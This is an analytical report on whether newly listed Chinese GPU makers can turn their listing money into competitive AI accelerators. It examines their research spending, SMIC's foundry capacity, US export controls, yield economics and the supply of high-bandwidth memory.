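With theoretical peaks of 100 to 300 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, many of the Chinese accelerators on sale in 2025 could calculate faster than the H20. However, the H20 has unusually fast memory for its calculating speed, and that matters more when a model is producing text, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters. Even the best of the Chinese group had less than a third of the H200's peak calculating speed.

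Moore Threads hasn't published full specifications for Huashan. According to Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Moore Threads Unveils AI Chip to Rival Nvidia* (2025), the company claims that the chip falls between Hopper and Blackwell in computing speed, memory bandwidth and links to other chips, and has more memory than both. TrendForce reports that Zhang also said Huashan beats the H200 in speed, bandwidth and memory.

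Together, those claims imply a 16-bit speed of between 989 and 2,250 teraflops, memory bandwidth of between 4.8 and 8 terabytes a second and more than 192 gigabytes of memory. The chip has two chiplets and eight HBM modules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moore Threads unveils next-gen gaming GPU with 15x performance*, so each module would have to hold more than 24 gigabytes. That would be a very good chip, about one Nvidia generation behind. But Moore Threads has only announced the chip, and still has to find a factory and a memory supplier that can produce in quantity.

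Such claims are harder to compare when they use different number formats. Computers can store a number in 16 bits, 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4), and each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed, as the H20's figures show. A chip with "1,000 teraflops" in FP8 is about as fast as one with 500 teraflops in 16-bit. The smaller formats are less precise, so developers can't use them for every calculation.

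Supporting low-precision number formats is still one of the better uses of research money, because it gets more computation out of chips made with the same manufacturing process. The C600 supports FP8, and Biren's next generation and Huagang will support FP4 as well. Nvidia supported FP8 in Hopper and added FP4 in Blackwell, so the Chinese companies are a few years behind but can copy an approach that has already proved useful.

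Moore Threads also claims that Huagang increases energy efficiency tenfold but compute density by only 50 percent. Design alone seems unlikely to improve efficiency that much. The comparison may involve a smaller number format, or a task that ran poorly on the old chips.

Results from real training runs are more informative. MetaX reports that its clusters use 60 to 80 percent of their theoretical speed in training. Meta, the American technology company, reported 38 to 43 percent for its Llama 3 model on Nvidia's H100, which has the same calculating speed as the H200. A 300-teraflop chip at 80 percent does 240 teraflops of useful work, and an H100 at 40 percent does 396. This reduces the H100's lead from more than three times to about 1.7 times.

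That calculation makes the Chinese chip look better than it should, because it combines the top of both ranges and the two companies trained different models. A slower processor is also easier to keep busy, because its memory and links can more easily keep up. But since memory and links affect how much of a chip's peak speed is used, Chinese designers can gain a lot by improving them even when they can't increase peak speed.

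### Eleven days of Nvidia's research

Biren spent 804 million yuan on research in the first half of 2026, Moore Threads 769 million, Iluvatar CoreX 559 million and MetaX 525 million, according to Yicai. Together they spent about 2.66 billion yuan (roughly $395 million), some 30 percent more than a year earlier.

Nvidia spent about $12.9 billion on research in its financial year to January 2025. At that rate, Nvidia would spend as much in 11 days as the four companies spent in six months. It would take about 25 days to match Moore Threads' research spending from 2022 to mid-2026, which was close to 5.9 billion yuan. The true gap is probably larger, because these figures compare the Chinese companies' latest spending with Nvidia's earlier spending, and Nvidia's budget has been growing.

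Even if Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren spent all the money from their listings on research, the total would match only about ten weeks of Nvidia's research spending.

The comparison overstates the difficulty. Nvidia's research budget also covers networking, gaming, processors for cars and a huge amount of software. Engineers cost less in China, where MetaX's research staff earned an average of 381,000 yuan (about $57,000) in the half-year. A follower can also skip some of the experiments the leader ran to learn what works. These advantages probably don't make up for a sixteenfold difference, but a company can design one good accelerator without matching all of Nvidia's spending.

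The listings seem to be raising research budgets. Moore Threads spent 1,340 million yuan on research in the first nine months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. About 571 million of that was spent in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than the quarterly average for the first half. Sales were also growing quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the listing.

MetaX was more cautious, raising its research spending by only 15 percent in the first half although it had nearly 3.5 billion yuan of listing money left. If a lack of cash had been holding its designers back before the listing, its spending would probably have risen more. But the company may need time to hire, or it may be waiting for the expensive stages of the third generation.

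### Finding and keeping engineers

Nvidia had about 27,000 people in research and development in January 2025, roughly 36 times as many as MetaX had in mid-2026. Four-fifths of MetaX's researchers were under 40, and about 70 percent had a master's degree or a doctorate.

The scarcest people are those who have taken a large GPU from first idea to volume production. Few companies have done this, so most of these people learned how at Nvidia or AMD. The founders of Moore Threads and MetaX left Nvidia and AMD years before their startups went public, which suggests that the chance to build and partly own a company attracted them at least as much as a large research budget.

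Share awards are more useful when a company is listed, because employees can eventually sell the shares on the market. Moore Threads lost about 1,001 million yuan in 2025, or 648 million excluding the cost of paying staff in shares, according to its annual report. That cost, 353 million yuan, was nearly three times the 2024 figure. The same calculation gives a cost of 77 million yuan for MetaX in the first half of 2026.

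Before it listed, Biren had a share scheme covering nearly two-thirds of its full-time staff. In June 2026 its shareholders approved two more, which run for ten years. Share awards cost it 40 million yuan in the first half of the year, compared with total staff costs of 445 million. Biren can use its high share price to compete for engineers without spending the money it raised. But the awards become less attractive if the share price falls, and awards that pay off may make experienced engineers rich enough to leave.

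MetaX increased its research staff by 17 percent in a year, while average pay fell by 6 percent, possibly because it hired mostly junior engineers. Junior engineers can take over testing and routine circuit work fairly soon, but it will be years before many of them can lead the design of a new GPU.

Chip engineers also have other employers to choose from. Huawei designs its own Ascend accelerators, and Alibaba has a chip subsidiary, T-Head. In September 2026 T-Head unveiled the Zhenwu V900, which it called the most powerful Chinese AI chip and says is about three times as fast as its predecessor. Volume production is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to Zhang (2026), in *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*. Alibaba can fund chip design from its other businesses and use the chips in its own data centres, whereas a listed GPU maker has to find outside funding and customers.

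### Making up for weaker chips with more of them

MetaX claims that good design can make up for the performance lost on an older manufacturing process, so it doesn't have to depend on the most advanced one. There is some truth in this. Huawei's Ascend 910B has twice as much on-chip memory as the first-generation chip, which should help bring its actual speed closer to its theoretical maximum, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

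But that kind of gain only brings a chip closer to its theoretical maximum speed. To raise that maximum, a designer needs more transistors, which take up more silicon and use more electricity on an older process than on a newer one. MetaX's plans don't suggest that it has avoided this problem, since it is designing its third generation for an "advanced process".

The alternative is to connect more chips. In an ordinary cluster, groups of accelerators exchange results over a network, while a linked system, often called a supernode or SuperPod, has connections fast enough for hundreds of accelerators to work almost like a single very large chip. This suits models too big for one chip's memory.

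Huawei has gone furthest in making up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend is only a third as fast as a Blackwell, but with more than five times as many chips, Huawei's system delivers 300,000 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, almost double Nvidia's, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. It also has 3.6 times as much memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, which works out to about two-thirds of a Blackwell's memory and two-fifths of its bandwidth per Ascend.

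The listed companies are following with their own multi-GPU systems. Moore Threads demonstrated a system of 256 GPUs in July 2026, according to TechNode's *Moore Threads packs 256 GPUs into its MTT C256 system* (2026), and MetaX can link up to 128. Biren has designed next-generation systems that link 16 or 128 GPUs electrically and 1,024 optically.

Optical links matter at that size because fast electrical signals fade within a few metres of copper cable. Light can carry data between many racks. Biren puts the parts that convert electrical signals into light right next to the processor package, which shortens the electrical path. An earlier system, LightSphere, uses optical switches to change which GPUs are connected. Biren says LightSphere raised training speed by more than 30 percent on typical models, and customers have installed it with several thousand accelerators.

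Extra research money probably helps most with links, switches and software, because engineers can improve them without waiting for a better factory process, and customers care about the speed of the whole system. According to Jiemian's *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance*, Moore Threads has a similar strategy of closing the gap through software, systems engineering and scale.

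The approach uses a lot of electricity. Estimates published after the launch of Huawei's CloudMatrix put its power consumption at about 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for Nvidia's system. CloudMatrix uses about 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of calculation. Running day and night, it would use about 2.8 million more kilowatt-hours a year than Nvidia hardware doing the same work. At an assumed price of 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost 1.4 million yuan a year, or about 3,600 yuan for each accelerator.

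Most buyers could afford that if they couldn't get Nvidia's chips. The number of accelerators required is a bigger problem. A Chinese customer can match one Nvidia system with about 230 Ascends, but each one uses scarce silicon, memory and packaging. Linking chips gives one customer a more powerful computer, but it doesn't increase the number of chips China can make.

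## Can money buy advanced chip manufacturing?

Money can buy a Chinese GPU maker higher priority for advanced wafers, but it probably can't add much to the total supply before the second half of 2027. US rules bar TSMC from making any chip for these companies that could compete with Nvidia's. That leaves mainly Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, whose factories ran at 97 percent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. SMIC is trying to expand but is held up by late machinery, not a lack of cash.

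### How US rules closed TSMC

Biren and Moore Threads lost access to TSMC after the US put them on the Entity List in October 2023. Chinese designers that stayed off the list could keep ordering from TSMC, as long as their chips fell below performance limits the US introduced in 2022 and tightened in 2023.

Those limits were hard to enforce. A foundry's contract may not let it study a customer's design closely enough to tell how fast the finished device will be. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, described how a designer could order a chip with just few enough transistors to avoid suspicion, then pay another firm to package it into a device above the limit.

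In January 2025 BIS therefore made foundries presume that any processor made at 16 nanometres or below was a controlled AI chip. Chinese designers could overcome this presumption in three ways, according to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an investigation of the foundry shortage by the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer. BIS could rule in advance that the chip wasn't controlled, the foundry could confirm that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or an approved packaging firm could confirm the same.

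A chip under that limit would be modest compared with Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, but it could still use a modern process. Some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect that day, deals mostly with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, but it also removed the two routes that relied on counting transistors. The rule applies based on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so ordering through a foreign subsidiary doesn't help (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A Chinese designer now needs either an advance ruling or a licence for the individual chip. A fast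 accelerator won't get the ruling, because the controls exist to stop such chips. Biren and Moore Threads are unlikely to get the licence, because they are on the Entity List.

TSMC responded by halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, two people told Reuters. It generally still offers Chinese designers its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. Those processes are far behind the ones used for most leading AI chips, which are 7 nanometres or less. Between 28 and 16 nanometres, foundries switched from flat transistors to upright, fin-shaped ones, which made chips much denser and more efficient.

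Samsung, the South Korean foundry, also suspended some shipments. A supply-chain source told the Economic Observer that some Chinese designers were still trying to get a share of Samsung's limited quota for trial runs.

In response to the rule, Enflame's shares fell 20 percent on 19 November, MetaX's fell nearly 15 percent and Moore Threads' fell 8 percent. Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX said their operations were normal.

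MetaX may be safer than its share price suggested. The same supply-chain source said that MetaX had largely completed a domestic manufacturing route for the C600 and faced little risk of interruption. Caixin reported in 2025 that the C700 would also use a domestic supply chain. Each foundry has its own process design kit, a package of layout rules and component data, so a company that starts switching foundries now must rework the layout, pay for new masks, wait for a trial batch and get customers to approve the result. This often takes months. Research money can pay for the switch, which is one of the few ways cash helps a designer get manufacturing it didn't have before.

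### Printing fine circuits without EUV

A lithography machine prints a circuit by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Netherlands has not allowed it to ship any to China.

SMIC has to work with deep-ultraviolet machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of these put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, and can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres. A 7-nanometre chip needs lines that repeat about every 40. (The "7" is the name of a generation and doesn't measure any part of the chip.)

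Factories get around this by printing the densest layers in several passes. In the simplest version, engineers divide the lines of one layer between two masks. The factory prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, then prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The finest layers need more passes, or a more complex method that uses the edges of the first lines to position the next.

Every extra pass uses the lithography machine again, so a layer that needs three exposures takes as much machine time as three ordinary layers. A factory with a fixed number of machines therefore finishes fewer wafers. More passes also require more masks, which add to the bill at tape-out, and more coating, etching and cleaning.

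Yield also falls, because each step is another chance for a particle or a flaw to ruin a chip. The passes must also line up to within a few nanometres. If the second set of lines lands slightly to one side, it may touch the first and cause a short circuit.

Chipmakers can still make 7-nanometre chips without EUV, as TSMC did with its first ones in 2018. TSMC then adopted EUV, but SMIC has to keep using the older method, which needs more passes with each generation as features get smaller.

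According to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* (2026), wafers take two to three times as long to make on SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process as at TSMC, and cost 40 to 50 percent more. SMIC's process is certainly slower and more expensive, but the exact figures are less reliable because the column's author writes under a pseudonym and gives no source for them.

### What defects do to the cost of a chip

A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, has room for about 90 dies of 600 square millimetres each. Dies are the separate pieces of silicon that become chips. The wafer's area equals that of 118 such dies, but fewer fit because rectangles leave gaps at the edge of a circle.

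If defects land on the wafer at random, the share of dies that escape them all is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A die of 600 square millimetres is 6 square centimetres. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre it has 1.8 defects on average, and the formula gives a yield of 16.5 percent, or about 15 working dies per wafer. At 0.1 defects the average is 0.6 and the yield is 55 percent, or about 50 working dies.

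If a wafer costs $10,000, each working die costs about $670 at the higher defect rate and $200 at the lower one. If the wafer with more defects also costs 45 percent more to make, its working dies cost about $970 each, nearly five times as much as dies from the other wafer. The defect rates and wafer price are illustrative, and SMIC doesn't publish its own figures.

The effect depends heavily on the size of the die:

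| Die area | Dies per wafer | Working dies at 0.3 defects per cm² | Working dies at 0.1 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² (a phone processor, roughly) | 640 | 474 | 579 |
| 300 mm² | 197 | 80 | 146 |
| 600 mm² (a large AI accelerator) | 90 | 15 | 50 |

Cutting defects by two-thirds increases the output of phone processors by 22 percent and more than triples the output of large accelerators. This fits what the supply-chain source told the Economic Observer, that China's advanced processes already had close to ideal yields on small dies but large AI dies would need more time.

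The formula underestimates how many chips a maker can sell, because some damaged dies are still usable. An accelerator contains many copies of the same calculating unit, so a designer can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip as a slower model. Chinese makers commonly do this, according to the same source.

Designers can also split a large chip into two smaller dies. At the higher defect rate, a wafer yields 80 working dies of 300 square millimetres, enough for 40 two-die accelerators, compared with 15 accelerators made from single large dies. The two-die design needs more packaging, and the gain disappears if the designer uses the second die to make a bigger accelerator. With two 600-square-millimetre dies in each accelerator, the same wafer yields enough for only seven. The supply-chain source warned that a maker could still deliver only a limited number of two-die chips even if its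 wafer quota rose somewhat. Moore Threads has chosen two dies for Huashan, and Biren is using chiplets in its next generation, so both will need a lot of wafers if they use the extra silicon for speed.

### How much advanced capacity China has

SMIC publishes a single capacity figure for all its processes, and most of that capacity has nothing to do with AI accelerators. At the end of September 2026 it could process 1.117 million wafers a month, counted as the older 200-millimetre size, or about 496,000 of the 300-millimetre size. A year earlier the 200-millimetre figure was 1.02 million, according to *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*. The increase was roughly 9 percent, equivalent to about 43,000 of the larger wafers a month.

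For the 7-nanometre class, TMTPost gives a target of 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and an output of 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for 4.2 million. But even at the poor yield in the example above, 2.6 million single-die chips would need only about 173,000 wafers, or two and a half months' output at the target rate. The line also makes other products, such as Huawei's phone processors, and won't have run at the target rate all year, but that may not explain the whole mismatch between the wafer and chip figures.

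According to the column, Huawei's 43 percent share also amounts to 15,000 wafers a month, which implies a total of about 35,000, half the target. If 35,000 is closer to the current level, doubling it would take most of SMIC's total growth for a year, unless SMIC converts older lines. A reasonable range for late 2026 is 35,000 to 70,000 wafers a month, though neither end is reliable.

TMTPost puts the yield at just over 50 percent in 2025, but that figure means little without the die size. For 600-square-millimetre dies, a 50 percent yield implies about 0.12 defects per square centimetre, which would be good. For 100-square-millimetre dies, it implies about 0.7, and at that defect density a wafer would produce one or two working large accelerators.

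Other assessments are vaguer, and they conflict. Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing research institute, as saying that China's 14- and 7-nanometre processes were progressing steadily and that the gap with the leaders was "no longer wide". He gave no yield or capacity figures. Lin Meibing, chief analyst at the Chinese semiconductor outlet ICTIME, said in the Economic Observer that foundries had already allocated nearly all the advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and that substantial new capacity would arrive only in the second half. His account is hard to reconcile with a line that doubles by the end of 2026.

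No other Chinese foundry is ready to take on some of SMIC's advanced production. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) described SMIC in August as the country's only 7-nanometre-class foundry. The most likely newcomer is Hua Hong, which TMTPost describes as still building up its advanced production. It mainly uses older, specialised processes to make products such as power-management chips. After it took over a sister company, its factories ran at 102.9 percent of their rated capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and its chairman, Bai Peng, said it could not meet at least half of its orders.

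SMIC has little spare capacity either. It used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter and 97.3 percent in the third. It slowed its engineering and research wafers to ship urgent orders. A foundry usually keeps about 5 percent of capacity for that work, according to an industry source in the Economic Observer. Cutting into that share hurts GPU makers, who need engineering runs to test new designs, and may also slow the experiments that reduce defects.

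### Who gets the wafers

In July 2026, about 15 chipmakers were competing for SMIC's 7-nanometre-class capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Liang and Li called this a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips.

Two accounts of how the wafers are shared agree on who comes first and differ on who comes second.

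| Customer | Share of 7-nanometre-class wafers in 2026, TMTPost | Expected place in 2027 deliveries, Economic Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 43% | First, by a wide margin |
| Cambricon | 9–11% (14% in another passage) | Among the rest |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 5–8% | Second |
| Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and others | Part of what remains | Scattered small shares |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because one counts wafers and the other counts finished accelerators, and the figures are a year apart. T-Head could also have moved up because Alibaba shifted orders from TSMC to Chinese foundries. Either way, the listed GPU makers are competing for the manufacturing capacity that larger customers leave.

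US sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC years before the other companies, which gave it a strong reason to help SMIC's process succeed and may explain its position there. A TMTPost column claims that Huawei's engineers worked beside the production line for three years and supplied more than 60 percent of the data SMIC used to improve its yield, and that Huawei has a five-year supply contract. The column also attributes Huawei's position to national priorities, state shareholders and local governments that co-own SMIC's factories. If the column is right, a GPU maker can't buy the same position, because Huawei earned much of it by working on the process when few others would.

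Some of the GPU makers' customers are also seeking manufacturing capacity for their own chips. Baidu, the Chinese search company, owns a chip designer called Kunlunxin that mainly used Samsung and has been moving production to SMIC, according to TMTPost. Since November, designers of phone processors, car chips and optical-network chips have also needed Chinese foundries for products that can't get US approval. Many of those chips are small, so a foundry gets more working chips from each wafer than it would making AI accelerators. But demand for accelerators is growing too, because the same US rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

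Smaller companies can win orders when larger ones have no chips to sell. An industry source quoted by TMTPost said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered from Iluvatar CoreX because Huawei couldn't deliver and Cambricon had only just resumed supply. If that is true, a company with a few thousand accelerators in stock can win a customer that would otherwise have ignored it, which is a good commercial reason to pay for wafers early.

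### What a prepayment can secure

A prepayment helps a foundry plan and gives it some protection if the customer cancels. In return, the customer may get a reserved quantity, an earlier delivery date or a fixed price. Without those benefits, a company such as MetaX, which has 2.2 billion yuan in prepayments across all its suppliers, could have nothing to sell next year.

While the factory is full, paying in advance for wafers has almost no effect for the country as a whole. Suppose a line produces 10,000 advanced wafers a month, and a GPU maker pays in advance to raise its allotment from 500 to 1,000. The wafers left for other customers fall from 9,500 to 9,000. Total output of accelerators rises only if the GPU maker gets more useful work out of each wafer than the customers it displaced.

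Paying suppliers early also helps less when every company does it. Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren all had large prepayments in mid-2026, and Cambricon was increasing its purchases of materials, according to TrendForce's *China’s AI Chip Makers Make Waves* (2026). A company that pays early may only avoid falling behind its competitors. Some of the money also goes into higher prices. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in August that the company would charge more for wafers in the third quarter, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026).

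Money doesn't always determine who gets capacity, either. The Economic Observer found that scarce capacity was shifting toward high-margin products and the largest customers. A well-funded GPU maker can try to make its orders higher-margin by paying more, but it can't quickly become as large a customer as Huawei.

A prepayment can increase total supply if the foundry uses the money, or the promise of future orders, to build more capacity, and foundries do make such deals. But Zhao said that popular machines now take 16 to 24 months to arrive, and scarce ones take longer. An expansion that began with a prepayment in June 2026 would receive many of its machines in 2028. By then, the listed companies hope to have sold their next generation of chips.

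### Did Biren secure "ample capacity"?

In August 2026 Biren Technology told investors that it had "secured ample capacity across key segments of the industry chain" for its next generation, and called its supply chain an advantage over its peers. It did not name a foundry or give a number of wafers or a delivery period.

Biren's accounts partly support the claim. Its cost of sales in the first half of 2026 was 708 million yuan, while its inventories and prepayments totalled 2,749 million yuan, nearly four times as much. If Biren turned all of that into products and sold them at the same profit margin, its revenue would be about 4.8 billion yuan, compared with 1.2 billion in the half-year. It then raised more money through a share placing in July. That could well be ample for a company of its size.

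But Biren has yet to receive the goods it paid for. The payments also cover services and every kind of component, so they don't show how many advanced wafers it has reserved.

Independent evidence is mostly less encouraging. In July, the same unsourced TMTPost column put Biren and Moore Threads at the very back of SMIC's queue and said that Biren was "still outside the door". The Economic Observer's source, who was more careful, said that companies which had set up domestic supply early, such as MetaX, were fairly safe. He said that some others, which he didn't name, were still moving new products onto Chinese production lines and couldn't be sure of their delivery dates. Biren may be one of them, since its next generation was approaching production at the time.

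Lin's statement that advanced capacity for early 2027 is nearly all taken is consistent with Biren's account, since Biren may already hold some of it. But it means Biren would struggle to get more if its new chip sold well or had a lower yield than expected.

On 25 November Biren's shares fell almost 25 percent in a day. This is odd because the company had officially lost access to TSMC three years earlier. Investors may have suspected that Biren still relied on foreign manufacturing, or expected companies newly cut off from TSMC to compete for its Chinese wafers. Both explanations suggest that Chinese manufacturing capacity is limited, but a share price is weak evidence about a supply contract.

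The claim is therefore believable if "ample" means enough for Biren's own plans, which are small compared with Huawei's, but Biren hasn't shown that it is true. The best test will be its next set of accounts. If the capacity is real, prepayments should turn into inventories and then into sales of the new chip. If prepayments keep growing while deliveries don't, Biren was probably too optimistic.

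### What it would take to enlarge the queue

The initial public offerings of Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren raised about $2.5 billion after costs, and Biren's July placing brought the total to about $3.4 billion. TMTPost puts SMIC's capital spending for 2026 at $8.1 billion. The $3.4 billion would cover about five months of that spending, and SMIC's quarterly revenue is nearly as large.

If SMIC spent about $8.1 billion to add 43,000 wafers a month, each wafer of monthly capacity cost about $190,000. At that price, $3.4 billion would buy capacity for about 18,000 wafers a month. This estimate mixes cheap and expensive processes and ignores spending on lines that haven't opened yet, and the money would buy far less capacity at 7 nanometres. Still, if the companies had put all the money into fabs and the machines had been available, they could have noticeably increased China's chip supply.

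The machines were not available. SMIC's capital spending fell to $1.09 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half the quarterly average for a yearly total of $8.1 billion, and Zhao blamed late deliveries. Some orders were taking more than 24 months, according to *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026). In the same quarter, SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion and its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier, so it wasn't short of customers' money.

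Part of the delay affects foundries everywhere, because they are all expanding at once. Export controls make it worse for Chinese foundries. In December 2024 the US added controls on chipmaking equipment and put 140 more organisations connected with advanced chip production on the Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Extra money can get a buyer an earlier delivery slot for an unrestricted machine, but it can't legally buy a machine that the exporter has no licence to sell.

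Chinese chipmakers stockpiled foreign equipment in 2023 and 2024, before some of the controls took effect. SMIC's depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on its factories and machines, was set to rise by about 30 percent in 2026, which suggests that it has been putting many of its earlier purchases into use. Such a stockpile allows several years of expansion, but it shrinks as factories install the machines, which still need foreign spare parts and servicing. SMIC may also have stockpiled the wrong mix of machines. A production line needs many types, and one missing type can hold up the rest. If SMIC still had a full set in storage, late deliveries probably would not have cut its spending plans so sharply.

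Chinese toolmakers could eventually replace some of the foreign suppliers. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's main maker of lithography machines, showed a model of a new machine in November 2026 and claimed that its images were comparable with those of foreign rivals. According to a company statement reported by Ma, several units had worked for long periods at leading Chinese factories, had helped produce more than 10 million wafers in total, and had been available more than 92 percent of the time.

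Reliable operation in real factories would be a considerable achievement, since a machine that prints well in a laboratory may still break down too often to be useful. But this is a "dry" machine, without the layer of water that sharpens the image, so it can't print the densest layers of a 7-nanometre chip as efficiently as the foreign machines SMIC uses now. It is better suited to the many coarser layers in every advanced chip. If SMIC moved those layers to Chinese machines, it could keep its best foreign machines for the layers that need several passes, and so make a larger number of advanced wafers with the equipment it already owns.

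## Can money buy high-bandwidth memory and packaging?

A GPU maker that gets its wafers also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The US has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024, and until late 2026 no Chinese company was known to mass-produce a recent generation. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, appears to have started mass production in November. Its profit in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twice what Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren have raised from all their share sales, so money from these GPU makers is unlikely to speed up its production much. Money should increase the supply of advanced packaging sooner.

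### Building a stack of memory

HBM uses the same kind of memory cells as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, but it has far more data connections. An ordinary memory chip lies flat on a circuit board and exchanges data with the processor over a few dozen wires, while an HBM stack has 1,024 data connections. In HBM3E, the generation CXMT is now making, each connection can carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second, or about 1.2 terabytes a second for the whole stack, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

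To fit in so many connections, the memory maker runs them vertically through the silicon. It etches thousands of narrow holes into each wafer, fills them with copper, then grinds down the back until the wafer is thinner than a human hair and the ends of the copper are exposed. After cutting the wafer into dies, it stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die that communicates with the processor, joining each layer to the one below with tiny solder bumps. CXMT's version has eight layers, with about 3,000 vertical connections in each, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026).

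Such thin dies bend and crack easily, and a bump that misses its partner can cut off part of the memory. Makers build in some spare connections, but they can't take out a bad layer after bonding. A serious fault in one layer therefore wastes the good dies above and below it. If each layer has the same independent chance p of surviving, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ:

| Layers that survive | Working stacks, 8 layers | Working stacks, 12 layers |
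|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

In October 2026, HardverFokusz.hu, a small Hungarian hardware site, put CXMT's yield at 30 percent for making the dies and 70 percent for stacking them, or about 21 percent overall. The total is close to other reports, but the split is less certain. If the split is right, about 95.6 percent of layers are added without a fatal fault, and CXMT's bigger problem is making good dies.

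At a yield of 21 percent, CXMT has to make 38 dies for every eight-layer stack it can sell. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, has a yield of about 70 percent and would need 11 or 12.

### What bandwidth does for a language model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the parameters it needs from memory. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. At one byte each, those take up 37 gigabytes.

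An accelerator with a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second can read 37 gigabytes about 86 times a second (3,200 ÷ 37), so it can produce at most about 86 tokens a second for one user. At 1.6 terabytes a second the limit is about 43, however fast the processor calculates. At these rates, a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before it answers would take just under two minutes to do so on the first accelerator and nearly four on the second.

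Real speeds for one user are usually lower than this estimate, because no chip sustains its full bandwidth, and calculation and communication between chips also take time. The accelerator must also read the data it has stored about the conversation so far. If that data came to another 10 gigabytes, the limit at 3.2 terabytes a second would fall from 86 tokens a second to 68.

Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The model's 671 gigabytes don't fit on one accelerator, so operators split it across several and can use their combined bandwidth. Some systems also guess a few tokens ahead and check them together. An operator with many users can read a set of parameters once and use it for all of them, which greatly raises total output. This works less well for a model like V3, because different users' tokens often need different parameters.

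### The controls and the stockpile

US export controls on HBM apply above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a limit low enough to cover every type in production when the controls were introduced. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron were the only producers at the time, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026). The two Korean companies have to comply because their factories use American technology.

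Chinese buyers had stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the ban. SemiAnalysis, in its study of Huawei's CloudMatrix, estimated the stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C accelerators with eight stacks each. It also described a way around the ban that works because memory already packaged with a processor counts under the rules as part of that processor. A packager outside China could attach HBM to a cheap chip with weak solder and ship the two together. The buyer in China then melted the solder and kept the memory.

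That stock must be much smaller now. Huawei, which probably held most of it, shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to market data in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). If each used eight stacks, Huawei alone needed about 4.6 million stacks in six months. At that rate, 13 million would last about 17 months, and two years have passed since the ban. Some of Huawei's accelerators use other memory, which would make the stock last longer.

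Less is known about where the listed GPU makers get their memory. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to raise output and had turned to unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). In September, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Huawei and Cambricon raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent as memory became more expensive.

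So a GPU maker with cash can still buy some HBM, and its customers seem to pay most of the extra cost. Importing a stack also adds to China's total supply, unlike prepaying SMIC for wafers. But the amount available depends on how much gets past export controls, and a newly listed company has good reason to be careful about buying HBM that evades them.

### "Fully domestic" chips and their memory

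MetaX's C600 is the best-known attempt by the listed companies to build an all-Chinese accelerator. TrendForce repeated a description of the chip as "fully domestically produced" and said in the same passage that it uses HBM3E.

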